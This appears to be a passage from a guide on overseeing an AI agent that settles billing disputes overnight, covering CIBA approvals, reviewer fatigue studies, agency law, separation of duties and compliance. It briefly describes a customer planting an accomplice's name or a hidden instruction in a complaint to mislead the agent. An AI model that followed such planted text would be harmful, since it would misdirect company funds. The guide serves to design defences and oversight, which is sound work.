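An ordinary OAuth request needs the person's browser. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a published standard that lets software ask for someone's approval without one. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give the example of a shopper who uses a phone to authorize a payment at a shop's terminal. South recommends CIBA for agents that need approval long after they got their instructions. For the $450 credit, it would work like this:

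1. The gateway contacts the authorization server directly and proves its own identity. It names one person to ask, for example by email address, and can add a short message and an expiry time.
2. The server immediately returns an ID for the request and the number of seconds until it expires.
3. The server contacts the approver, usually on a phone, checks who they are and asks for a decision.
4. The gateway gets the answer in one of three ways. It can keep asking the server (poll), wait for a notice and then collect the result (ping), or have the server send the result to it (push).
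5. If the approver agrees, the gateway receives an access token and the request ID stops working. If the approver refuses, it receives the error `access_denied`.
6. The checker repeats its checks, and the gateway issues the credit.

While the approver is deciding, a gateway that polls gets `authorization_pending`. If the request expires, the gateway gets `expired_token` and has to make a new request.

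The agent shouldn't choose whom to ask. A customer could write that an accomplice at the company handles these refunds, and the agent might send that person the request. The gateway should take the approver's name from the company's on-call list.

CIBA has an optional defense against unwanted prompts called a user code, a secret that the person gives the software before it may contact their phone. Fernandez and colleagues forbid the software to store the code, so an agent can't use one at 02:40 without waking the person to ask for it. The company therefore has to rely on controlling which software may send requests.

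### What fits in the request

The message in a CIBA request was originally meant to match two screens. For example, a shopper who sees the same code on the terminal and the phone knows that both belong to one payment. Nobody is looking at the agent's screen overnight, so the message has to explain the request instead.

The message to the employee may have little room for an explanation. Auth0 limits it to 64 characters and doesn't allow dollar signs. The length limit is Auth0's choice, since the standard only recommends a short plain-text message and Curity's *Backchannel-authentication (Section)* gives a default maximum of 10,000 characters.

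A better option is to send the details as data. Auth0 and IBM both accept CIBA requests that include `authorization_details`, the same structured format that can put a dollar limit in a token. Truora's *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* describes a product that shows tables and attachments to the approver, along with a form to fill in.

The company could also use an approval queue, a list of pending credits inside the billing system.

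| | CIBA | Approval queue |
|---|---|---|
| How the approver finds out | A prompt on their phone | By opening the queue, unless the system also sends an alert |
| What the approver sees | A message, and structured details if the product supports them | The whole case, including both charges |
| Who can answer | One named person | Anyone with the right to approve |
| How long the request lasts | Often a few minutes | As long as the company chooses |
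| What the gateway gets back | A token | A decision stored with the case |

The queue is better for deciding on the $450 credit because the approver can look at the charges there. It won't notify anyone, but the company can add a phone alert that links to the case. CIBA is more useful if the billing system has no queue, or if the company wants stronger evidence of who approved.

### An approval for one credit

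A "yes" through CIBA can permit more than the approver intended. The request ID works only once, but the gateway exchanges it for an ordinary access token, which can be reused until it expires. If the token's scope is writing to billing cases, the gateway could use it to issue several credits. The standard also allows the server to include a refresh token, which could turn a single approval into lasting access. The company should turn off refresh tokens for these requests.

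Chen and colleagues want approval of a high-impact action to cover its exact details, and the system to check that the action matches those details before it takes effect. For this credit, the gateway should store the case number, customer, amount and two charges with the approval, and compare them again just before it issues the money. Anthropic's planned one-time grants would need to be tied to the exact action in the same way.

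Suppose an approver agrees to a $450 credit at 02:50. Five minutes later the customer writes again, and the agent raises the credit to $480. That is still below Maria's $500 maximum, but nobody has approved $480, so the $450 approval has to lapse. It also lapses if the agent switches to another case or customer, or if the right amount turns out to be $300, but the agent can issue $300 under the mandate without a new approval.

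An approver may want to change the credit instead of accepting or refusing it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products with checkpoints where reviewers can attach comments or modifications. The gateway should treat a modified credit as a new one and check it from the beginning.

### When the request arrives hours after the instruction

Chen and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who tells her assistant on Monday morning to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant checks her calendar and the weather and looks for a park. On Tuesday afternoon it asks for permission to book a spot and add the event to her calendar.

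By then Alice may not connect the request with what she said on Monday. An ordinary consent screen shows her two scopes, `parks.book` and `calendar.write`, which could easily look like an attempt to trick her. She probably wants to know which park and whether it charges a fee, but she can only grant or deny the request. Chen and colleagues call this "context collapse". They point out that OAuth has no standard way to tell the user the reason for a request, or to let the user ask a question before answering.

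An on-call approver has less context than Alice, because someone else gave the instruction. The request for the $450 credit should therefore supply it:

| What to show | In this case |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | Maria's own words from the afternoon, and the limits she approved |
| Why the agent is asking | $450 is above $400 but below $500 |
| The exact action | The customer, the case number and the $450 credit |
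| The evidence | Both charges, taken from the billing system |
| What needs judgment | Whether the customer might have bought the same thing twice |
| Whether the company can undo it | Yes, if the credit goes on the next bill |
| What happens without an answer | Maria gets the case at 09:00 |

The approver should see the customer's message separately, with a label, because it could mislead them as well as the agent. The agent's summary could mislead them too, so the amount and customer they see should come from the request that the gateway will carry out.

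The approver also needs more than one way to say no. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about how they give agents permission. It recommends separate ways to reject one action and to reject a whole approach. Here, that could mean one button to refuse the credit and another to stop the agent for the night.

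Some evidence suggests that better requests lead to better decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent has copied raw invoice rows into the file. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

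| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

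Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. It is uncertain whether also stating the consequence helped, because only 20 people used each screen and the estimated range for the added effect includes zero. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The checker should therefore settle whatever it can before anyone sees the request, so that the approver decides only what the checker can't.

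### When a supervisor answers for Maria

The company may prefer to ask an on-call supervisor and let Maria sleep. Auth0 (2025) shows how to do this with CIBA. In its example, a zoo's agent has to get a coordinator's approval by push notification before it starts an emergency protocol.

If the supervisor approves the $450 credit, it rests on the supervisor's authority. The checker must confirm that the supervisor is allowed to approve $450 that night, and the company's rules on separation of duties may exclude some substitutes. The mandate should also say who can stand in for Maria, so that the checker can reject an approval from anyone else.

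The billing record can easily misrepresent the supervisor's role in a credit. CIBA returns a token that represents the person who answered. If the gateway uses that token, the credit appears under the supervisor's name. If it uses Maria's token and treats the supervisor's answer only as a "yes", the log shows Maria Ortiz and leaves out the person who made the decision. With either token, the record needs to list the supervisor as approver, along with the agent and the mandate that sent the case to a person.

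A supervisor with a $1,000 limit could also approve the credit for the $620 duplicate, which Maria can't. But Maria's mandate requires the agent to refuse that credit, so the gateway shouldn't present it to the supervisor as a request under her mandate. The supervisor can issue the credit separately or approve a mandate of their own.

### If nobody answers

Auth0 limits a CIBA request to five minutes, and Curity defaults to 15. These times suit a shopper with a phone in hand, but a sleeping supervisor will probably miss a prompt that expires after five minutes.

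The gateway could send another request each time one expires. If each request expires after five minutes, that would mean 52 requests for one credit between 02:40 and 07:00. Someone who has received 20 of them may approve the credit just to make them stop. The NHI Management Group sensibly advises companies to log and report an expired request instead of retrying automatically.

The company should decide in advance what silence means. It should never mean approval, which leaves three options:

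| If nobody answers | What the company does | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keeps the case open until Maria starts at 09:00 | Waits a little over six hours for the $450 |
| Refuse | Rejects the credit and closes the dispute | Has to complain again about money the company owes |
| Reassign | Asks the next person on the list | Waits less if that person answers, but otherwise waits until morning |

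Holding the case is best for most duplicate charges. After the mandate expires at 07:00, the agent can't issue the credit, but Maria can because it is within her own limit. The message to the customer should say that someone will review the case in the morning, without promising the credit.

Refusing when the employee doesn't answer makes sense for something like a limited-time offer, where a late "yes" is useless. But if a customer is owed a debt, refusing because the employee missed a phone alert is the wrong decision.

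Reassigning the request is worthwhile if the delay does harm, for example if the double charge has left the customer unable to pay rent that morning. But it wakes a second person who may know even less about the case, so the company should reassign the request only once or twice and then hold it. The gateway must also cancel the first request before it sends the next one. Otherwise two people could approve the same credit, or one could approve it after the other has refused.

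### How carefully people review requests

The largest recent test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which was replacing them in its programming tool. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the tool's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands.

Anthropic's experiment is more convincing. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

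Anthropic had a product decision to defend. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a supervisor who approves a real payment. But that difference doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because the testers had as much at stake at the end as at the beginning.

Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with. They also come less often and describe a whole piece of work, which makes them easier to judge than a single command.

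*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had too little information for the user to make an informed decision, with some reports involving both. Reports of failures can't show how often review works, but these do show that too many prompts can lead people to turn them off.

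Maria's employer can measure this itself by occasionally sending the approver a request to credit a second charge that never happened. The gateway would be set to block the credit whatever the approver answers. If the approver agrees to several of these requests, the approvals aren't protecting the company.

### Asking about every write or only the exceptions

By default, OpenAI's workspace agents ask for approval before every write action, which is any action that changes something in a connected app, such as sending a message or deleting a file. The agent's builder can change the setting to "Never ask" or choose a different rule for particular actions. With the default, the agent would need a person's approval for the $340 credit as well as the $450 one.

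This is a sound default for an untested agent. It works before anyone has written a mandate, and it gives a person a chance to catch an action that the mandate's author didn't foresee. OpenAI also can't know whether a given builder's agent will edit a draft or pay a customer.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives this approach some support. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. Another saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

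People who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones, compared with 53.9% for the group with the model's help and 39.6% for the group with rules. The rules themselves let few unwanted actions through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The size of the gap is uncertain because Yan added some people to the rules group without random assignment.

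But those asked to approve every action still let through 40.3% of the unwanted ones, even though they had only 18 decisions to make. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more decisions. Requiring approval for every write may work well for an agent that makes a few changes a day, but badly for one that settles disputes all night. South describes an agent that makes hundreds of small changes to an advertising budget in seconds, too many for anyone to review one at a time.

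South suggests letting routine actions proceed and using CIBA to ask a person about unusual ones. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly lets the automated check handle his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review himself. Anthropic has since made automated checks the default in most of its apps for individuals and small teams, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

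For overnight credits, it is better to require approval only for exceptions, if the company has a mandate and a checker that enforces it. Maria's mandate avoids the main weakness of the rules in Yan's study because only one of its five limits requires a person's decision. If the agent handles 30 disputes and two are above $400, the supervisor gets two requests instead of 30, each with the evidence attached.

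While Maria is at her desk, the company can still start with OpenAI's default. For a few weeks she would approve or refuse each credit the agent proposes, and her refusals would show where the mandate needs to be stricter. Her approvals would be weaker evidence, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, as Salerno and colleagues warn. Even after a month of approvals, someone should check a sample of those credits against the customers' accounts before the company raises the $400 limit.

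## Who is responsible for the settlement

Maria can issue a $340 credit because her employer lets her spend its money. An AI agent acting for her at 02:10 may pass every technical check, but those checks don't show that her employer allowed her to delegate this work to software. If she wasn't allowed to, she, her employer and the customer may disagree about who pays for a credit that shouldn't have been issued.

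US courts mostly answer such questions with the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors, summarizes this law in a restatement that courts often follow, though it isn't legislation. Under the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship arises when one person (the principal) and another (the agent) agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

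The company is the principal, and Maria is its legal agent. The AI agent is neither. DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter (its lead drafter), explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program can't be either because it isn't a person who can hold rights and owe obligations. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter or a fax machine, and whoever uses the program bears the consequences.

### Whether Maria may use software for this work

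A legal agent has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to take the action. Maria's employer told her to settle disputes of up to $500. It probably didn't tell her which tools to use, so the answer depends on her implied authority, meaning what she could reasonably take the instruction to include.

Open Casebook, a site for law textbooks, uses the example of someone who has to repair a car's brakes. That person hardly needs separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but the job doesn't extend to opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives a closer case. At 3 p.m. a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when the postal service would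 have cost $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority, because the matter was urgent and the manager hadn't said how to send the document.

A spreadsheet that helps Maria find double charges is like the socket, but an AI agent that decides disputes while she sleeps is much less like it, because the company relied on her judgment when it gave her the $500 limit. She could reasonably believe that she may use a tool her department already runs overnight. She would have trouble defending her use of a tool she had signed up for herself, especially if company policy forbids sharing passwords, because a legal agent must also follow the principal's lawful instructions.

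If Maria asked a colleague to cover for her, the rules on subagents would apply. She could appoint a subagent only if she had actual or apparent authority to do so, and she would be responsible to the company for the colleague's conduct. California's rule, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349*, lets a legal agent delegate in only four cases, and in none of them if the principal has specially forbidden it:

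1. The act is purely mechanical.
2. The agent can't lawfully do it herself, but the subagent can.
3. Local custom allows such delegation.
4. The principal has specially authorized it.

These rules are about people, so they don't apply directly to a program. They are still a good guide to what an employer would expect, because it would be odd if Maria needed more permission to rely on a trained colleague than on software. Matching two charges on one invoice is nearly mechanical, but she should get special authorization for disputes that aren't, such as whether someone promised a discount by telephone.

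Some acts cannot be delegated. If the law requires a particular official to decide a refund personally, a decision by anyone else doesn't count, even if the mandate allows it.

The company can avoid most of this uncertainty by stating in writing which types of dispute the AI agent may settle and for what amounts. The agent's authority to issue the overnight credits then comes from the company's decision rather than from Maria's reading of her job description.

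### What the customer can rely on

A customer who receives a message about a $340 credit doesn't know whether the credit was authorized. Even if Maria had no right to use the AI agent, the company may have to honor the credit because of apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal (here, the company), and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

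DeMott describes a 1917 case, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, about a record company that held recitals to compare live singers with their recordings. The company had privately told its agent to promise the singers only fees that depended on each recital's revenue. The agent promised them unconditional fees, which were standard in the music business, and the court held the company to his promise. A customer likewise has no reason to suspect that a billing department has a private $400 limit.

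Apparent authority has limits too. In a 2006 case, a man with an email address at a company called Recovery Express ordered scrap railcars from CSX Transportation and paid with a check for $115,757.36, which bounced. CSX sued Recovery Express and lost, because an email address shows some connection with a company but not the power to make large purchases for it. Similarly, a customer can reasonably believe a billing message about a $340 refund but should be suspicious if the same message offers $34,000 in goodwill.

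Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the company withdraws Maria's billing rights at 01:00, the customer has no way of knowing that at 02:10, and Maria may not know either. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a revocation takes effect when the other party, here Maria, has notice of it. She may therefore legally keep her authority until she wakes up, even though the checker stopped accepting it at 01:00.

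### The statute on electronic agents

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

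That describes the AI agent well, but an "electronic agent" in this sense is a tool, not a legal agent. The drafters' comments explain that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, "since the tool has no independent volition of its own".

One of the Act's rules relevant to the overnight credit attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, including an act carried out through a program. The drafters' example is a computer that sends purchase orders when stock runs low. A "person" can be a corporation, so the company can't disown the credit by saying its software issued it.

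Under the second rule, programs can form contracts even if nobody reviewed what they did. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* is one state's version of the rule. According to the drafters, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The company therefore can't argue that the credit has no effect because Maria was asleep and nobody intended it.

However, the Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves the question of Maria's authority to other law. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions. But they foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts to interpret the definition if that happened.

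A Canadian case reached the same result without this statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Desai and Riedl cite, a customer relied on wrong fare information from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a $340 billing dispute is the kind of case such a tribunal would hear.

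### If the credit was correct

If the company did charge the customer twice, it owed the customer $340 whether or not Maria had the right to use the AI agent. The credit paid that debt, and reversing the credit would mean the company owed the $340 again.

If the company later learns how the credit came about and decides to let it stand, it may also ratify what Maria did. American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the definition of ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Ratification gives the act the same effect as if the principal had authorized it from the start. Since a program can't be a legal agent, the company would presumably be ratifying Maria's decision to use the software.

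The company can't ratify by accident, however. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that the principal must know all the material facts. In one case, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and kept the money. The client later accepted $25,000 from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The court refused to treat accepting that payment, by itself, as approval of the settlement. Closing the month's books with hundreds of overnight credits in them would likewise be weak evidence that the company had approved Maria's use of the AI agent. South African law is especially strict and counts a principal's conduct as ratification only if it has no other reasonable interpretation.

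### If the credit was a mistake

Now suppose the customer had bought the same item twice, so that both charges were genuine. The company has given away $340, and it may have claims against several parties:

| Claim | If the credit was correct | If the credit was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Customer against the company | None left, because the credit paid the debt | The customer may argue that the company has to honor the credit |
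| Company against the customer | None | The company may be able to reverse the credit |
| Company against Maria | No loss to recover, though she may have broken a rule | Depends on her authority and how careful she was |
| Company against the operator that runs the AI agent | None | Depends on the contract and on whether the AI agent broke an agreed limit |
| Company against the vendor that sold the software | None | Depends on the contract |

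The customer's case is separate from the others. The company can't refuse to honor a credit just because it blames Maria, and if the company wins against the customer, that doesn't prove Maria did anything wrong.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets individuals undo some of their own errors when they deal with a company's software, such as typing the wrong quantity when the software gives them no chance to correct it. The company can't use this rule for its own software's errors, which the Act leaves to the contract and the general law of mistake. The company's position is probably strongest if the customer lied about the double charge, or if the credit is still on next month's bill. It is weaker if the customer asked an honest question, received a clear message that the money was theirs, and spent it.

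The claim against Maria depends mainly on what she did before she went home. A legal agent must act with the care and competence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and in return, as Desai and Riedl explain, the principal must cover the costs the agent incurs while acting within her authority. If the company approved the tool and Maria set sensible limits, the company should bear the loss. If she copied her password into an unapproved tool, she exceeded her authority and the company may have a claim against her.

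Even then, the company can't avoid responsibility to the customer by saying that the AI agent acted on its own. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for harm an employee causes while on a "frolic", the legal term for pursuing a private purpose. DeMott rejects the comparison for software, because a program that malfunctions unexpectedly is still the user's tool.

Suppose the company decides to honor the mistaken credit to keep a good customer. Ratifying an agent's act can release the principal's claims against the agent, but DeMott notes that legal systems tend to soften this effect, since a principal might ratify only to avoid a larger loss. The company can therefore honor the credit without necessarily giving up a claim against Maria.

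### Claims against the operator and the vendor

The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (June 2026) separates two kinds of dispute over payments made by AI agents. The first is between the user and the bank, and the law mostly favors the bank. If a company and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody authorized it. The $340 was a credit on a bill, which doesn't involve a bank, but if the AI agent had sent it to the customer's bank account, the company could not have expected its bank to make up the loss.

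The second dispute is between the user and the provider of the AI agent, and no payment statute settles it. Courts have to decide case by case, based on what the user said, how the AI agent interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin expects most of the trouble to come from details nobody mentioned. For example, an AI agent might book a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

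Maria's mandate could leave a similar gap. It allows credits for duplicate charges but may not specify whether a pending payment counts as a duplicate. If the AI agent credits a pending payment, the company will say no sensible person would have done so, and the provider will say the credit was within every limit.

Goodwin advises providers to define how much discretion the AI agent has over anything the user hasn't specified, and to keep a retrievable record of what the user reviewed and approved. This is also good advice for the company, which will need the same record to prove that the AI agent exceeded its authority.

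The contract may decide the matter first. Desai and Riedl expect AI agents to come with the usual software terms, which disclaim perfect operation. Before the first night, the company should try to get the operator to accept liability if the AI agent breaks a hard limit, such as $500 per dispute. An operator can reasonably promise to enforce such a limit but is much less likely to guarantee good judgment within it, so the company should expect to bear losses from poor judgment within the limit. A small company may have too little bargaining power to make the operator liable even for breaches of the limit.

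### Three employees' names on one decision

Companies use separation of duties, which means dividing a transaction among several people so that nobody can both cause an improper payment and conceal it. Maria can issue small credits by herself, but suppose her employer requires three people for anything above $500. For the $620 duplicate, Maria opens the credit, a supervisor approves it, and an accountant posts it to the company's books.

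To save time, all three connect their accounts to the same AI agent:

| Step | Name in the log | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Open the $620 credit | Maria Ortiz | The AI agent |
| Approve it | The supervisor | The AI agent |
| Post it to the books | The accountant | The AI agent |

Each account has only the rights it should have, and a program that looks for three different names will find them. But nobody has checked anybody else's work. If the AI agent misreads the complaint, or the customer has hidden an instruction in it, the same error can pass through all three steps.

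PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks companies whether they test separation of duties across the whole chain of a transaction or only for each identity within each system. The second test would miss this problem, especially if the three steps happen in different systems.

Using three AI agents helps less than it appears to. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model lack the different perspectives of a human team, so one flaw in the model can affect them all. A sentence that misleads the first agent may well mislead the other two.

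The company should count whoever or whatever makes each decision, not the names on the accounts, and it should not let any AI agent take more than one of the three steps. This is easier if the AI agent has its own account or the log records it as the actor. A person should approve the $620 credit. Whoever writes the checker's rules should not also approve the mandate. Someone other than Maria should compare the night's credits with the customers' accounts in the morning.

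Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* summarizes guidance that companies should match human review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use. By that standard, a $340 credit doesn't need three people to handle it.

### When financial reporting rules apply

Separation of duties is a general practice, but for some companies it is also part of a legal obligation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of companies publicly traded in the United States to assess internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep published accounts reliable. Privately owned companies usually have no such duty, though their lenders or auditors may ask for similar controls.

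*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), by the consulting firm Uniqus, argues that an AI agent that performs any activity affecting financial reporting belongs in the Sarbanes-Oxley program from its first test to its retirement. A refund agent that used its whole $2,000 limit every night would issue $730,000 in credits a year, and a wrong definition of "duplicate" could affect a large share of them. Whether that matters to the published accounts depends on the size of the company.

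Many companies organize these controls around a framework from COSO, a group of five accounting and finance associations. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, 2026), which COSO commissioned, applies that framework to generative AI. Emett recommends treating a model's output as a claim that needs validation, and notes that ordinary separation of duties in accounting systems is still necessary.

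When a company buys its AI agent, the vendor's paperwork may not cover these risks. Vendors often supply a SOC 1 report, in which an auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect customers' financial reporting. KPMG cautions that a standard report may not address risks specific to AI agents, and that certificates of good AI governance generally don't address controls over financial reporting. The company should check whether the report's control objectives name the AI agent, and which controls customers are expected to operate themselves.

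### When every user needs a unique account

PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, also applies if the billing system stores, processes or transmits payment card data. Much of the standard may not apply if another company handles all the card payments and Maria's system shows only that the customer paid $340.

If the standard does apply, having the AI agent sign in as Maria is hard to justify. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* permits sharing only in exceptional circumstances, so that every action can be attributed to an individual user ID. Settling disputes every night is routine, so the exception doesn't cover it.

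Giving the AI agent its own account avoids the sharing problem, but Schellman, a firm that assesses compliance with the standard, says application and system accounts should have only the privileges they need. For the overnight work, that means the agent should be able to issue credits but not view card numbers.

Requirement 8.6.1 covers software accounts that can also be used to log in interactively, as a person does. According to WithPCI, it has been mandatory since March 31, 2025. Cloudaware says companies must prevent interactive use except in exceptional circumstances, when they must get management's approval, limit the time and confirm which individual is using the account. The rule makes sense for an administrator who borrows a software account, but it is less clear how it applies to an AI agent that works through the login page every night because the billing system offers nothing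 else. The company should ask its assessor before setting this up.

### The case for a named owner

The company can afford one mistaken $340 credit, but if the AI agent repeats the mistake every night, somebody has to notice and change the limits. The threat of a lawsuit or dismissal might make a careless employee more careful, but Desai and Riedl point out that software doesn't respond to penalties as people do.

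Emett therefore recommends that every generative AI tool have a named owner responsible for its objectives, risks and controls. KPMG wants companies to keep an inventory that names each AI agent's owner, and Blackburn and colleagues include a responsible person or role in each agent's registration. Customer service staff then know whom to call about a strange credit, and the finance department knows who has to explain it.

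The objection to naming an owner is that they may be blamed for something they could not have stopped. Maria was asleep at 02:10, and even awake she could not have followed an AI agent through dozens of disputes as fast as it settled them. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, argues that monitoring and enforcement might not work for AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Naming an owner doesn't solve that problem, and it could make matters worse if managers think that having someone to blame excuses them from paying for a checker.

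Emett's partial answer is that owners must have the authority to make changes as well as accountability for the results. Maria fails this test because, although she can lower the amounts in her mandate, she probably can't change the checker, replace the model or overrule a manager who wants the disputes settled overnight. The head of billing is a better choice because they can do these things, or at least insist on them.

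The company should also judge the owner on decisions the owner had a chance to make. Suppose the AI agent credits a dozen customers who had simply bought the same item twice. If the owner never tested the definition of "duplicate" on old disputes, or ignored a complaint about the same error a week earlier, the owner is at fault. If the owner tested the definition and kept the nightly total of credits low, and a customer still got $90 with a convincing lie, the company should accept the loss as part of working this way. If the operator switched to a different model at midnight without telling anyone, the company should start with the operator when assigning fault.

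The owner doesn't have to be awake all night, but somebody with the power to stop the AI agent should be on call. If nobody is, the owner knows that at 17:00 and is responsible for letting the AI agent run anyway.
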